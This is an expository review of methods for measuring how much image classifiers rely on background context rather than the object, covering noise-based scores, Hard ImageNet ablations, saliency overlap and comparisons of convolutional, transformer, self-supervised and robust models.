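Dividing by the largest possible gap is meant to correct for this, but it assumes that a model is equally robust to noise in both regions. Fine-grained noise probably hides the texture of fur more than it hides a stretch of blue water. A model that relied equally on the animal and the water would then lose more accuracy from noise on the animal and get a positive RCS.

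Stronger noise would hide more, and the results depend on its strength, $\sigma$. Singla and Feizi raised $\sigma$ to 2.0 for two classes in which a network had classified every clean image correctly. Its core accuracy was still about 40% for triumphal arch but close to zero for ostrich. Moayeri and colleagues found that the RFS of transformers rose with the noise level, while that of ResNets stayed mostly stable. Two models' ranking can therefore change with $\sigma$. RCS uses a single value near the low end of the range they tested.

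### Regions of unequal size

RCS uses the same $\sigma$ in the core region and in the context, whatever their sizes. If the object is small, most of the noise in the two tests falls on the context, which lowers core accuracy more than it would for a large object. Enlarging the core mask has the opposite effect. A model's RCS therefore depends partly on how much of the image the masks cover, and a positive score does not show that the model relies more on a patch of the object than on an equally large patch of context.

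Comparisons between models are safer, because every model is tested with the same masks. Moayeri and colleagues also repeated their analysis with noise of equal $\ell_2$ length in both regions and got similar results. Region size therefore does not seem to explain the differences they found between models, although it can reverse the result for a single class, as with the house finch.

### Noise as an unfamiliar input

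Singla and Feizi avoided black regions because these are unfamiliar to models, but Wang and colleagues point out that partly noisy images are unfamiliar too. Sensor noise affects a whole photograph rather than stopping near an object's outline. A model may respond to the noise itself, for example by treating it as a texture, and lose accuracy even if it never used the features the noise obscures.

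Noise in the context may also disturb how a network represents the object. Moayeri and colleagues found indirect evidence of this when they replaced backgrounds with plain grey and trained a new linear layer on the resulting features. The object was intact in every image and the new layer could learn to do without the background, but only the transformers kept their accuracy. They suggest that changing one region of an image affects the representation of other regions much less in transformers than in ResNets. If so, some of the accuracy that a ResNet loses from noise in the context comes from damage to its core features, and RCS would overstate its reliance on context.

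Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, call the general problem missingness bias, meaning that a model reacts to whatever replaced a region and not to the loss of its content. They avoid replacing anything, since a vision transformer can process an image with one patch missing. They remove each of the 196 patches in turn and record how much the probability of the right class falls. They then divide the average fall for patches outside the object's bounding box by the average for patches inside it. A ratio above 1 means that the context had more influence than the object. A second score compares the most influential patch outside the box with the most influential one inside it, which can reveal a small cue such as a watermark.

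The method can miss a model's dependence on the water as a whole, because removing one patch leaves all the others and may hardly change the prediction. It also works only for transformers, since a ResNet needs a value at every position in the image.

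## Hard ImageNet and the removal of the object

RCS does not cover the 15 ImageNet classes in which workers labelled all five neural features spurious. Moayeri and colleagues therefore built Hard ImageNet, in which people outlined the objects of these classes by hand. The outlines also allow ablation, a more drastic test than adding noise, in which researchers remove the object from the image and check whether a model still predicts its class.

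### Fifteen classes with no core feature

The classes are dog sled, howler monkey, seat belt, ski, sunglasses, swimming cap, balance beam, horizontal bar, patio, hockey puck, miniskirt, space bar, volleyball, baseball player and snorkel. It is unusual for all five of a class's neural features to be labelled spurious, and Moayeri and colleagues infer that these classes have very strong spurious cues. None of the five features for dog sled responds to the sled. Two respond to trees, two to dogs and one to dogs in snow.

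Hard ImageNet doesn't claim that its 15 classes have the strongest spurious cues in ImageNet, or that models ignore context in the other 985. This caution is justified, because five neural features of one network can capture only two or three distinct cues, as in the tree and dog examples.

Another method also picks out mostly different classes. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper removed the objects from ImageNet's validation images and used software to fill the holes with plausible surroundings. They measured how often ConvNeXt-Base, a convolutional network, still predicted the original class. They name eleven classes in which it often did, including gondola, canoe and geyser. Only two of the eleven, snorkel and volleyball, are in Hard ImageNet.

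### How workers drew the masks

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk drew the masks. To qualify, a worker had to outline one object from each class and reach an overlap of at least 0.65 with the correct masks. (The Pascal VOC contest, a standard test of object detection, counts anything above 0.5 as a success.) Those who passed saw the correct answers and some advice on common errors before they started. Moayeri and colleagues mixed in images with known masks, which made up 5% of the training images and 10% of the validation images. The average overlap on these checks was 0.76. They dropped workers who did very badly and had those workers' masks redrawn.

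The dataset has masks for 19,097 training images and 750 validation images, and keeps ImageNet's split between the two. Five workers outlined the object in each validation image, and a pixel counts as part of the object if at least three of them included it. Most of the individual masks agreed closely with the final one, but a few hardly overlapped with it. The training masks were not corrected this way, so they probably contain some errors of the same kind. The dataset also ranks the training images in each class by spuriosity.

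### Three ways to remove the object

Moayeri and colleagues remove the object from the validation images in three ways:

- They colour all the object's pixels mid-grey.
- They colour the whole bounding box around the object grey, which also hides its outline.
- They cover the box with a neighbouring piece of the image, repeating the piece if it is too small.

If an image contains several of the objects, each gets its own box, to keep as much of the context as possible. The project's website, *Hard ImageNet Dataset* (Moayeri, Singla and Feizi, 2022), describes the drop in accuracy after the objects are removed as a proxy for how well a model attends to the object.

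For comparison, they apply the same ablations to the 20 ImageNet classes that make up RIVAL10. They use only images from ImageNet's validation split, because RIVAL10's own test set includes images that ImageNet models have trained on.

After the objects were removed from the Hard ImageNet photographs, a small DeiT transformer choosing among all 1,000 ImageNet classes still gave the missing object's class for more than half of them, regardless of the removal method. This is several times the rate for the comparison classes. Swin, a transformer whose self-attention covers only small windows of the image at a time, showed a similar contrast. On Hard ImageNet, greying out the object lowered Swin's accuracy from 80.59% to 61.19%, so it kept about three quarters of its correct answers. On the comparison classes, accuracy fell from 86.96% to 30.13%, and Swin kept about a third.

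Hard ImageNet also tests a frozen DeiT and a frozen ResNet-50, each with a new final layer trained on the 15 classes alone. With the object greyed out, DeiT's accuracy fell from 96.8% to 84.2% and ResNet-50's from 94.3% to 75.9%. These figures are harder to interpret, because picking the right class from 15 takes much less evidence than picking it from 1,000. Guessing alone gives 6.7% accuracy with 15 classes, compared with 0.1% with 1,000.

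Other researchers have since used the ablated images to test training methods. *Views Can Be Deceiving* (2024) treats lower accuracy on them as a sign that its self-supervised ResNet-50 relies less on context. But a network that is worse at recognising objects in general will also classify fewer ablated images correctly, so accuracy on the intact images matters too.

### Whether a forced choice makes the answer reasonable

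A classifier must output one of its classes, even when none of them fits. If someone removes the puck from a photograph of hockey players on a rink, "hockey puck" may still be the best label available, since ImageNet has no class for hockey players or rinks. Counting that label as a mistake would then be unfair.

Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge this objection, but reply that a network should at least become much less confident when the object is gone. They therefore also averaged the probability that the network gives to the original class. Like accuracy, this probability fell much less for Hard ImageNet than for RIVAL10. They conclude that either measure will do, and they report accuracy because it is easier to interpret.

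The confidence analysis shows that the high accuracy does not come from cases where the original class barely beats the others. It doesn't fully answer the objection, though, because the softmax also forces a choice between classes. The probabilities must add up to 1, and they depend only on the differences between the class scores. Suppose a network gives "hockey puck" a score of 12 and the next best class a score of 4, and all other classes are negligible. The probability of "hockey puck" is then 99.97%. If removing the puck lowers the class's score to 8, its lead is halved, but its probability is still 98.2%. Confidence can therefore stay high even when the object contributed a lot to the score.

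The comparison with RIVAL10 has the same problem. When the truck is removed from a street scene, several other ImageNet classes may fit the image, but hardly any fit a rink with the puck removed. Part of the difference between the two datasets could therefore come from the list of classes rather than from the networks.

A fairer test would let the model answer that the object isn't there. Hosseini and colleagues ran such a test by asking multimodal language models whether they could see the object. They removed every image patch that touched the object, then compared images in which the class's strongest spurious cue was most evident with those in which it was least evident. They also tested the models on completely black images. The table shows how often each model answered "yes".

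| Model | Object removed, strong cue | Object removed, weak cue | Black image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 50.2% | 37.2% | 6.6% |
| Llama-3.2 | 31.5% | 20.4% | 4.9% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 45.7% | 34.6% | 0.0% |

Models can wrongly identify a removed object as present even when "no" is an available answer. But these are different models from the classifiers, and the strongest cue accounts for only 11 to 13 percentage points of their wrong answers. The rest may come from other context in the photographs or from the missing patches. Hosseini and colleagues warn that the images are unlike anything the models trained on, which probably makes them harder.

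### The outline of the missing object

A grey patch shaped like sunglasses in the middle of a face still looks a lot like sunglasses. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) finds that the shape of an object's mask can help a network predict the class, and *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that a mask can reveal the class through its shape alone.

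The grey box was meant to hide the object's outline, but on Hard ImageNet it makes little difference to the accuracy of some networks. Swin's accuracy is 61.2% with only the object greyed out and 60.0% with the whole box greyed out, so few of its correct answers can depend on the outline. VGG16, an older convolutional network, drops from 46.6% to 41.4%, but this drop may not come from losing the outline, because the box also hides some of the context. The box around a diagonal ski, for example, can contain a large area of snow.

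### Saliency alignment

The third test in Hard ImageNet, after ablation and RFS, leaves the photograph unchanged. It measures how much a network's GradCAM heatmap overlaps with the object's mask.

GradCAM usually starts from the maps in the last convolutional layer. Write $A^k_p$ for the value of map $k$ at position $p$, $Z$ for the number of positions and $s_c$ for the score of class $c$. GradCAM first calculates how strongly the score responds to each map, averaged over all positions, and then adds up the maps with these averages as weights:

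$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_p \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A^k_p}, \qquad M_p = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_p\Big).$$

A ResNet averages each map over all positions and multiplies the average by the weight $w_{ck}$, so the derivative is $w_{ck}/Z$ at every position. $M_p$ is therefore exactly what position $p$ adds to the class score, with negative contributions set to zero.

Moayeri and colleagues keep the parts of the heatmap with values above 0.5 and calculate their overlap with the mask. Every network they tested had a lower overlap on Hard ImageNet than on the RIVAL10 classes. For DenseNet-161, another convolutional network, the overlap was 18% on Hard ImageNet and 44% on RIVAL10. In the photographs with the lowest overlap, the heatmaps highlight the cues a network uses instead of the object, such as the dogs in front of a sled, the legs below a miniskirt, and the ice and stick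 near a puck.

Some of the lower overlap must come from the objects being small. Even if a ResNet's coarse heatmap marks only the 32-by-32-pixel cell containing a 16-by-16-pixel object that the model recognises, the overlap is only 256 / 1,024, or 25%.

### Swin and VGG16 change places

The three tests give contradictory results for Swin and VGG16. The table shows accuracy in percent, RFS with noise of strength 0.25, and saliency overlap in percent.

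| Network and classes | Intact | Grey object | Grey box | Tile | RFS | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin, Hard ImageNet | 80.59 | 61.19 | 59.97 | 59.30 | −0.01 | 4.28 |
| VGG16, Hard ImageNet | 71.83 | 46.63 | 41.37 | 42.86 | −0.53 | 16.80 |
| Swin, RIVAL10 classes | 86.96 | 30.13 | 25.18 | 18.50 | 0.44 | 6.64 |
| VGG16, RIVAL10 classes | 76.74 | 6.88 | 3.03 | 3.44 | 0.80 | 30.08 |

On Hard ImageNet, Swin keeps 76% of its accuracy when the object is greyed out, while VGG16 keeps 65%. This suggests that Swin relies more on context, as does its low saliency overlap. But RFS suggests that VGG16 relies more on context. Its RFS of −0.53 means that noise in the context harms it far more than noise on the object, while Swin is about equally affected by both.

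The contradiction arises partly because the tests measure different things. Ablation tests whether a network can still give the right answer from the context after the object is removed. RFS compares how much accuracy a network loses when the object is noisy and the context is intact with how much it loses in the reverse case. Swin's results fit those of a network that can recognise skiing equally well from the skis or from the snow. Such a network will keep most of its accuracy without the skis, but it will also lose little accuracy when either region is noisy, so its RFS will be near zero.

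Each test may also distort VGG16's results, in opposite directions. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small patches of ImageNet photographs. As they removed more patches, a ResNet-50 increasingly predicted classes such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle", which describe the pattern of black squares rather than what remained of the picture. They found the same problem in VGG16. A vision transformer was affected much less, even when they blacked out the patches instead of dropping them from its input. Grey patches may therefore lower VGG16's accuracy for reasons unrelated to the missing object, which would make it look less reliant on context than it is.

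This is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Jain and colleagues did not test Swin, and they mostly removed many scattered patches rather than one region. They also found a smaller bias with very large patches. In Hard ImageNet, the tile ablation covers the object with real image content, and VGG16 still keeps less of its accuracy than Swin (60% compared with 74%).

Noise could have the opposite effect. Objects in Hard ImageNet are small, so noise in the context covers most of the image, and a network that is sensitive to noise will lose much of its accuracy whichever region it relies on. VGG16 has the lowest RFS of the four additional networks that Moayeri and colleagues tested on Hard ImageNet, but the highest on the RIVAL10 classes, where the objects are larger. Its score may depend as much on where most of the noise falls as on which region it uses.

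### Why saliency overlap compares poorly across architectures

The overlap between Swin's heatmap and the object is very low even on the RIVAL10 classes, at 6.64%. Yet greying out the object there lowers Swin's accuracy by 57 percentage points, so Swin clearly depends on the object, and the heatmap must be failing to capture some of that dependence.

GradCAM's weights are exact for a ResNet because every position affects the score in the same way. In a vision transformer with a class token, the score comes from that token, and patches affect it only through self-attention. A patch's effect therefore varies with its position, which GradCAM's averaging hides. Self-attention also mixes information between patches, so a heatmap can highlight the water beside a ship even though the network used the ship.

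*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods for explaining predictions, including GradCAM, on eight networks. The methods that worked best on convolutional networks were often not the best on transformers. The paper attributes some of the failures to Swin's windows, which restrict how gradients pass between distant patches and can leave artefacts along the window edges. It did not study Hard ImageNet, so the windows are only a possible reason for the 4.28%.

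Researchers also apply GradCAM to different parts of a transformer. According to *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), some heatmaps show the importance of patches and others show attention from the class token, and it is often unclear which kind a paper used. Similar-looking heatmaps may explain different things, so the overlaps for Swin and VGG16 may not be comparable.

In the RIVAL10 study, Moayeri and colleagues found that networks with very different RFS had similar average overlaps. The overlap differed much more between classes than between networks. Overlap is therefore more useful for finding the classes and photographs in which one network attends to areas outside the object than for ranking networks.

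### Small and off-centre objects

Moayeri and colleagues suspect that models rely on context in these 15 classes because the objects are small and far from the centre of the image. Pucks and swimming caps are small. Skis and space bars are long and thin, so a square photograph of one contains mostly background. Snorkels and balance beams usually appear with something much larger, such as a swimmer or a gymnast.

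Cropping makes this worse. Most ImageNet models are tested on a square cut from the middle of the photograph. This usually enlarges the object relative to the image, but it helps little when the object is near the edge, and can cut the object off. The crop never removes more than 25% of an object in the RIVAL10 classes, but in Hard ImageNet it sometimes removes the whole object. A network can then classify the image, which is still counted as intact, correctly only by using context.

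Some classes don't fit this explanation. Howler monkeys and baseball players are fairly large and central, and patios fill much of the image. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the cues in these classes are easy to recognise, such as dense foliage or the green grass and brown dirt of a baseball field. Small objects also affect the measurement. When the researchers gave both regions noise of equal total length, which removes the bias against large regions, networks with a retrained final layer had a similar RFS on both datasets at low noise levels. Part of the negative RFS may therefore come from the size of the context rather than from how much the networks use it.

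The fifteen classes differ in many ways, so comparing them can't separate the effect of object size from that of cue strength. Across all of ImageNet, *Corner Cases* found a weak link between strong cues and small or off-centre objects.

### Varying size and position separately

Fatima, Jung and Keuper therefore built Hard-Spurious-ImageNet, in which they control each object's size, position and background. They cut out the contents of each object's bounding box and filled the hole. They then resized the cut-out to a square 56, 84 or 112 pixels wide and pasted it onto a 224 by 224 pixel background, either in the centre or in the top right corner. The background is either the object's own or one from a randomly chosen class. This gives 12 combinations, each with 50 test images per class.

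The table shows the accuracy of two of the five networks in the paper's main comparison. On ordinary images, ConvNeXt-Base gets 85.9% right and ResNet-50 gets 80.2%.

| Network and object size | Own background, centre | Own background, corner | Random background, centre | Random background, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base, 112 pixels | 79.8 | 76.5 | 67.4 | 60.9 |
| ConvNeXt-Base, 84 pixels | 74.4 | 70.1 | 50.8 | 46.5 |
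| ConvNeXt-Base, 56 pixels | 59.6 | 50.1 | 20.2 | 15.0 |
| ResNet-50, 112 pixels | 72.4 | 70.2 | 55.9 | 55.6 |
| ResNet-50, 84 pixels | 62.2 | 56.8 | 23.4 | 24.2 |
| ResNet-50, 56 pixels | 45.8 | 36.7 | 11.8 | 6.8 |

The background matters much more when the object is small. With a central object, a random background lowers ConvNeXt-Base's accuracy by 12 percentage points at 112 pixels and by 39 points at 56 pixels. ResNet-50 loses 17 and 34 points at the same sizes.

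Position has a smaller effect, and the results don't show that it makes networks depend more on the background. Moving the object to the corner usually lowers accuracy on both backgrounds, and in five of the six rows the gap between the backgrounds is no wider in the corner than in the centre. The evidence therefore supports object size more strongly than position as a cause of this dependence, although Fatima, Jung and Keuper tested only one corner.

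They made a second version with backgrounds from classes that ConvNeXt-Base often recognised without the object, such as snorkel and canoe. They pasted animals with distinctive features, mostly dogs, onto these backgrounds. With the smallest objects in the corner, ConvNeXt-Base got 1% right and the other four networks got none, so strong background cues can make a network misclassify a small object almost always.

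The design has some weaknesses. Bounding boxes include a rim of the old background, which probably helps the networks a little. If an object has no box, it stays in the background, and the image shows two objects. Shrinking also removes detail, so a small object is harder to recognise on any background. ConvNeXt-Base scores 20 points lower on the smallest central objects than on the largest, even on their own backgrounds.

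But the lost detail can't explain most of the failures on random backgrounds. After Fatima, Jung and Keuper trained a ResNet-50 further on equal numbers of images from all 12 combinations, it recognised 54% of the smallest objects in the corner of a random background, compared with 7% before. The objects were still recognisable, but the original network had not learned to recognise them at that size against an unfamiliar background. The experiment leaves open whether small objects in the training photographs cause networks to learn to use context, since the original networks were shown the resized objects only at test time.

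## Supervised and self-supervised models compared

In 2022, Singla and colleagues compared 42 models by relative core sensitivity (RCS), the normalised gap between a model's accuracy when noise is added to the context and its accuracy when noise is added to the core region. RCS averaged 0.41 for convolutional models and 0.23 for transformers, and they concluded that transformers rely more on context. Self-supervised training lowered average RCS by 0.15 for ResNets but raised it by 0.10 for transformers. Adversarial training lowered the ResNet average from 0.44 to 0.38.

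The table below splits the results by architecture and training. Its averages are calculated from the published figures for each model, excluding the four CLIP models.

| Group | Models | Points lost, noise in context | Points lost, noise in core region | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised convolutional | 13 | 3.1 | 28.6 | 0.46 |
| Supervised transformers | 14 | 4.8 | 13.3 | 0.23 |
| Self-supervised ResNets | 3 | 8.2 | 27.6 | 0.31 |
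| Self-supervised transformers | 4 | 7.3 | 25.3 | 0.33 |
| Robust ResNets | 4 | 7.8 | 35.4 | 0.38 |

### Where the gap between architectures comes from

The supervised transformers have a low RCS mainly because they lose less than half as much accuracy as the supervised convolutional models when the noise is on the object. When the noise is in the context, they lose only slightly more than the convolutional models. Most of that difference comes from ViT-T/16, a very small transformer that loses 24 points, and without it the transformers lose 3.3 points on average. If transformers relied more on context, one would expect context noise to reduce their accuracy much more.

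Transformers may tolerate noise well because they can still recognise the object through it. Moayeri and colleagues found that transformers generally tolerated noise better than ResNets in both regions, and that larger models tolerated it better, especially among transformers. Or transformers may be able to name the object from either region alone, as Swin's results on Hard ImageNet suggested. Adding noise to the whole image would help distinguish these explanations, because a model that relies on whichever region is clean would then lose much more accuracy. The published table doesn't include this test.

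### DeiT-B, Swin-S and ResNet-50

RCS is meant to correct for differences in noise tolerance, but results for three models show that the correction is incomplete. The last row of this table is calculated from the published results and is not a measure that Singla and colleagues used.

| | ResNet-50 | DeiT-B/16 | Swin-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on clean images | 7.8% | 4.2% | 6.4% |
| Points lost, noise in context | 7.75 | 1.13 | 0.46 |
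| Points lost, noise in core region | 34.64 | 4.14 | 4.36 |
| RCS | 0.464 | 0.219 | 0.221 |
| Core loss divided by context loss | 4.5 | 3.7 | 9.5 |

Noise in the context lowers ResNet-50's accuracy almost seven times as much as DeiT-B's, yet DeiT-B has less than half the RCS. The errors that DeiT-B already makes on clean images lower its score, as the robust ResNet-50's errors on clean images did. DeiT-B misclassifies 4.2% of the images without noise, 5.4% with noise in the context and 8.4% with noise in the core region. For Swin-S, 93% of the errors with noise in the context were already present without noise.

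Dividing one loss by the other removes these errors and puts Swin-S well above ResNet-50. Swin-T, a smaller version, also moves above it, with a ratio of 7.9. The other 12 supervised transformers stay below ResNet-50, with ratios between 2.0 and 3.8. Of the 13 supervised convolutional models, only Inception-V4 and VGG19 fall below ResNet-50, and four lose no accuracy from noise in the context.

So most supervised transformers still look more dependent on context than most convolutional models, though DeiT-B is now much closer to ResNet-50. But the ratio is unreliable when the losses are small. If Swin-S had lost 1 point from noise in the context instead of 0.46, its ratio would have been 4.4, just below ResNet-50's.

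### Architecture or training method

Singla and colleagues suggest that transformers rely more on context because they lack suitable built-in assumptions about images. Their table allows a rough test because it includes ConViT, a transformer that starts with a convolution-like preference for nearby patches. If this explanation is right, ConViT should score higher than DeiT, but its three versions average 0.18, compared with 0.21 for the three DeiTs. Swin, which restricts attention to small windows, also averages 0.21.

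These three families have similar scores despite their different designs. Singla and colleagues note that all three follow DeiT's training procedure, which heavily alters the training images. They conjecture that these alterations may sometimes damage the object, so that a network learns to use the rest of the image instead, but they say this needs further experiments.

DeiT and the original vision transformer (ViT) have much the same architecture but different scores, which gives some support to the idea that training matters. RCS is 0.20 for DeiT and 0.31 for ViT in the small version with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and 0.22 and 0.27 in the base version. Moayeri and colleagues also found much lower relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) in DeiTs than in ViTs on RIVAL10, their dataset with human-drawn masks. On many individual photographs, noise in the background harmed DeiTs more than noise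 on the object. But the ViTs also trained on the larger ImageNet-21k, so either the extra data or the milder alterations could explain their higher scores.

Patch size does seem to matter. When the patches grow from 16 to 32 pixels wide, RCS falls from 0.31 to 0.20 for the small ViT and from 0.27 to 0.18 for the base one. Moayeri and colleagues also found lower RFS with larger patches. A larger patch is more likely to contain parts of both the object and its surroundings, which could make the two harder to separate. However, the base ViT loses about 5 points from noise in the context with either patch size. Its RCS falls because it loses less from noise in the core region with the larger patches.

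### What self-supervised training changes

The seven self-supervised models in the 2022 table use three training methods. SimCLR and MoCo-v3 learn by matching altered copies of the same photograph, while DINO trains a network to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself. The table includes SimCLR with a ResNet-50 only, and MoCo-v3 and DINO each with a ResNet-50 and two transformers. All seven models have a final linear layer trained with ImageNet's labels.

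DINO's ResNet-50 has an RCS of 0.343, and its small transformer with 16-pixel patches has 0.344. With MoCo-v3, the ResNet-50 scores 0.28, the small transformer 0.34 and the base transformer 0.29. The gap between architectures disappears, or slightly reverses, when both are trained with the same self-supervised method. This is the best evidence in the table that architecture alone does not explain the difference between 0.41 and 0.23, although the gap returns among the CLIP models.

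The reported gain of 0.10 for self-supervised transformers depends heavily on which supervised models they are compared with. The supervised group includes Swin and ConViT, while DINO and MoCo-v3 use the plain ViT design. The gain is only 0.02 to 0.03 over supervised ViTs of the same size and patch width, and 0.07 to 0.14 over DeiTs.

The gain also probably does not mean less reliance on context. The self-supervised transformers lose 7.3 points on average from noise in the context, more than the supervised ones. They have a higher RCS because they lose even more from noise on the object. Their ratios of core loss to context loss range from 3.1 to 3.6, no better than the DeiTs' 3.4 to 3.7.

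The drop for ResNets is better supported. The self-supervised ResNet-50s have both lower ratios and lower RCS than the supervised one, and the RIVAL10 results agree. On RIVAL10, SimCLR had the second-lowest RFS of any group, and contrastive training in general (SimCLR and CLIP in that study) lowered RFS for both architectures. SimCLR was also among the models that lost the most accuracy when Moayeri and colleagues replaced the background with plain grey. Its training task, matching two crops of the same photograph, may partly explain this. If the photograph shows an otter in water, the crops may share more of the water than of the otter, and the network can match them by representing the water.

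DINO and MoCo-v3 both date from 2021. The comparison predates DINOv2 and DINOv3, which were trained on far larger collections of images, so these averages may not apply to them. Scores in the table also vary a good deal within one architecture, depending on how the model was trained.

### Adversarial training and the size of the attack

The reported fall from 0.44 to 0.38 compares the average for an ordinary ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 with the average for four robust versions, two trained against changes to the image of length up to 1 and two against changes of length up to 3. The two with weaker adversarial training average 0.45, slightly above the ordinary networks, and the two with stronger training average 0.31, so the fall comes entirely from the stronger training.

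On RIVAL10, robust ResNets had the lowest RFS of all groups, but the size of the adversarial changes allowed in training made little difference. Moayeri and colleagues were surprised that these networks relied more on the background, because earlier work had linked this reliance to being easily fooled by adversarial changes.

Errors on clean images lower the robust ResNet-50's RCS. Such errors distort the RIVAL10 results less, because every model there had more than 90% accuracy. The RIVAL10 results are therefore better evidence that adversarial training increases reliance on context, at least in tests that use noise.

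### Transformers at rising noise levels

On RIVAL10, transformers sometimes had lower RFS than ResNets at low noise levels, but the transformers' RFS rose as noise increased. The 42-model comparison used only mild noise, so its ranking of the two architectures might not hold at higher noise levels.

Moayeri and colleagues suggest that transformers adapt, paying more attention to the object as the image gets noisier. The formula may produce some of the rise by itself. Take a hypothetical model that gets 5% of clean images wrong and always loses four times as much accuracy from noise on the object as from noise in the background. Mild noise costs it 4 points and 1 point, so its error rates are 9% and 6%, and its RFS is

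$$\frac{9-6}{9+6} = 0.20 .$$

Stronger noise costs it 20 points and 5 points, which gives

$$\frac{25-10}{25+10} = 0.43 .$$

The score more than doubles even though the model relies on the two regions in the same proportion as before. Models that tolerate mild noise well are the most likely to show this rise, because at first most of their errors are not caused by the noise.

Transformers kept their accuracy well when backgrounds were replaced with plain grey, while robust ResNets and SimCLR lost the most. This is a separate reason to doubt that transformers depend heavily on context. Tolerance of faint noise can't explain the result, because plain grey completely removes the background's content.

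The class also affects the result, often more than the model does. Models of similar size scored low on ships, except for ViTs, which relied mainly on the object in every class that Moayeri and colleagues examined this way.

### Testing models on their own training images

Every network in the 42-model comparison except the CLIP models was trained on the Salient ImageNet test images and their labels. A model that has memorised a photograph may recognise it from whatever the noise leaves visible, so the results may not apply to new photographs.

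The ResNet-50 that Singla and colleagues trained without these images had very different results, averaged here over four runs.

| | Standard ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 trained without the test images |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 92.2% | 74.4% |
| Core accuracy | 84.5% | 52.0% |
| Spurious accuracy | 57.6% | 12.1% |
| RCS | 0.464 | 0.624 |

The second network, which memorised the test images, has an RCS 0.16 lower than the first. It also trained without the usual random alterations to its images, and probably for less time, with only 15 passes through the data. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any of these differences.

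The direction of the change is also uncertain. The second network's core and spurious accuracy average 32%, which is below 50%, so the other case of the RCS formula applies to it. If the score used error rates for both networks, the second would get only 0.29. Noise in the context lowers its accuracy by 22 points and noise in the core region by 62. The ratio is 2.8, compared with 4.5 for the standard network. By both measures, the second network, which had not seen the test images, depends more on context.

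Seeing the test images may also help some models more than others, for example because a larger network can memorise more. To find out, someone would have to retrain several architectures without the test images, changing nothing else.

### Eighty-nine models without added noise

Wang and colleagues measured the spuriosity gap of 89 models on validation photographs, without adding noise or using training images. The models included supervised and self-supervised versions of ResNets and transformers, robust ResNets, CLIP models and networks built from simpler layers. They argue that drops in accuracy caused by noise can't reasonably be compared across such different models, some of which were trained on noisy images.

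To compare models of different overall accuracy, Wang and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts accuracy on the low-spuriosity photographs from accuracy on the high-spuriosity ones. A model above the line does better without the usual context than its other results would suggest. Zero-shot CLIP models were furthest above the line on average and robust ResNets furthest below it. Between these extremes they found only weak differences, so their results don't support a large general gap between transformers and convolutional models, or between supervised and self-supervised ones. (Their introduction gives the two extremes in reverse order, which contradicts the detailed results.)

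The low position of robust ResNets agrees with the RIVAL10 results, but the method may exaggerate it. Wang and colleagues rank the photographs by neural features of a robust ResNet-50, and those features add to that network's own class scores. The features therefore add less to its score for the class in the lowest-ranked photographs. Other robust networks may have learned similar features and be at the same disadvantage.

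### Whether training data matters more than training method

Wang and colleagues conclude that a model's bias depends far more on its training data than on how it is trained. They averaged the spuriosity gap for each class over all the models, and for each model over all the classes. The variance among the class averages was 3.1 times the variance among the model averages.

They also correlated the class-by-class gaps of each pair of models. The average correlation was 0.69, where 1 would mean that the two models' gaps rise and fall together perfectly. At 0.69, one model's gaps account for just under half of the variation in another's. (One appendix gives 0.69 as the squared correlation, but the main text and the chart of all the pairs give it as the correlation itself.)

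A separate experiment compared a supervised ResNet-50 with a small DeiT. For each of the 5,000 labelled pairs of class and neural feature, Wang and colleagues altered the region that the feature responds to in three ways:

- They removed its colour.
- They blurred it, which destroys fine texture.
- They cut it into patches and turned each one at random, which breaks up shapes.

Removing the colour from a European green lizard's body, for example, made a model misclassify it. Rotating patches of the books on a bookcase made a model label the image "tobacco shop". The two networks' accuracy losses correlated at 0.724 across the features and alterations. The networks differed most when patches were rotated, which often lowered the ResNet's accuracy but barely affected the transformer's.

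This is good evidence that different models learn many of the same cues, but it doesn't show that they rely on them equally, because correlation doesn't measure the overall level of reliance. If noise or missing context reduced one model's accuracy exactly twice as much as another's in every class, the correlation would still be 1. Architectures could therefore differ in how much they rely on context overall, even with correlations of 0.69 and 0.724.

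The comparison of variances has another weakness. Each class's gap depends on only 20 photographs, the same ones for every model. If a class's low-ranked photographs happen to be difficult, both the variance across classes and the correlation between models increase. Such accidents largely cancel out in a model's average gap, which draws on more than 7,000 photographs.

Nearly all the models were trained on ImageNet, so the study mostly holds the training data fixed. It shows that models trained on the same data have similar biases, as one would expect if the data caused them. A stronger test of this would be to change the data and keep the architecture the same.

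### The effect of a larger labelled dataset

Neuhaus and colleagues used Spurious ImageNet, their collection of photographs that show a cue without the object, to compare networks trained only on ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes with versions first trained on ImageNet-21k. The table gives the mean area under the curve (AUC), where a perfect network scores 1.

| Network | 1,000 classes only | ImageNet-21k, then 1,000 classes | ImageNet-21k only |
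|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L (convolutional) | 0.803 | 0.910 | 0.943 |
| ViT-B (transformer) | 0.850 | 0.917 | 0.931 |

Pretraining on ImageNet-21k roughly halves both networks' distance from a perfect score. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that ImageNet-21k has separate classes for flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus. Learning a separate label for feeders should make a network less likely to treat one as evidence for a hummingbird. ImageNet-21k is also much larger, which could explain part of the improvement. But size alone is probably not the main reason, because models pretrained on other very large collections did not score better than those pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

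Some of the benefit of pretraining on the larger dataset disappears when the networks train further on the 1,000 classes. Neuhaus and colleagues say this further training does little harm because the transformer drops only from 0.931 to 0.917, but ConvNeXt-L drops more than twice as much. Even with the larger pretraining dataset, spurious features still strongly affect classes such as flagpole and bookshop.

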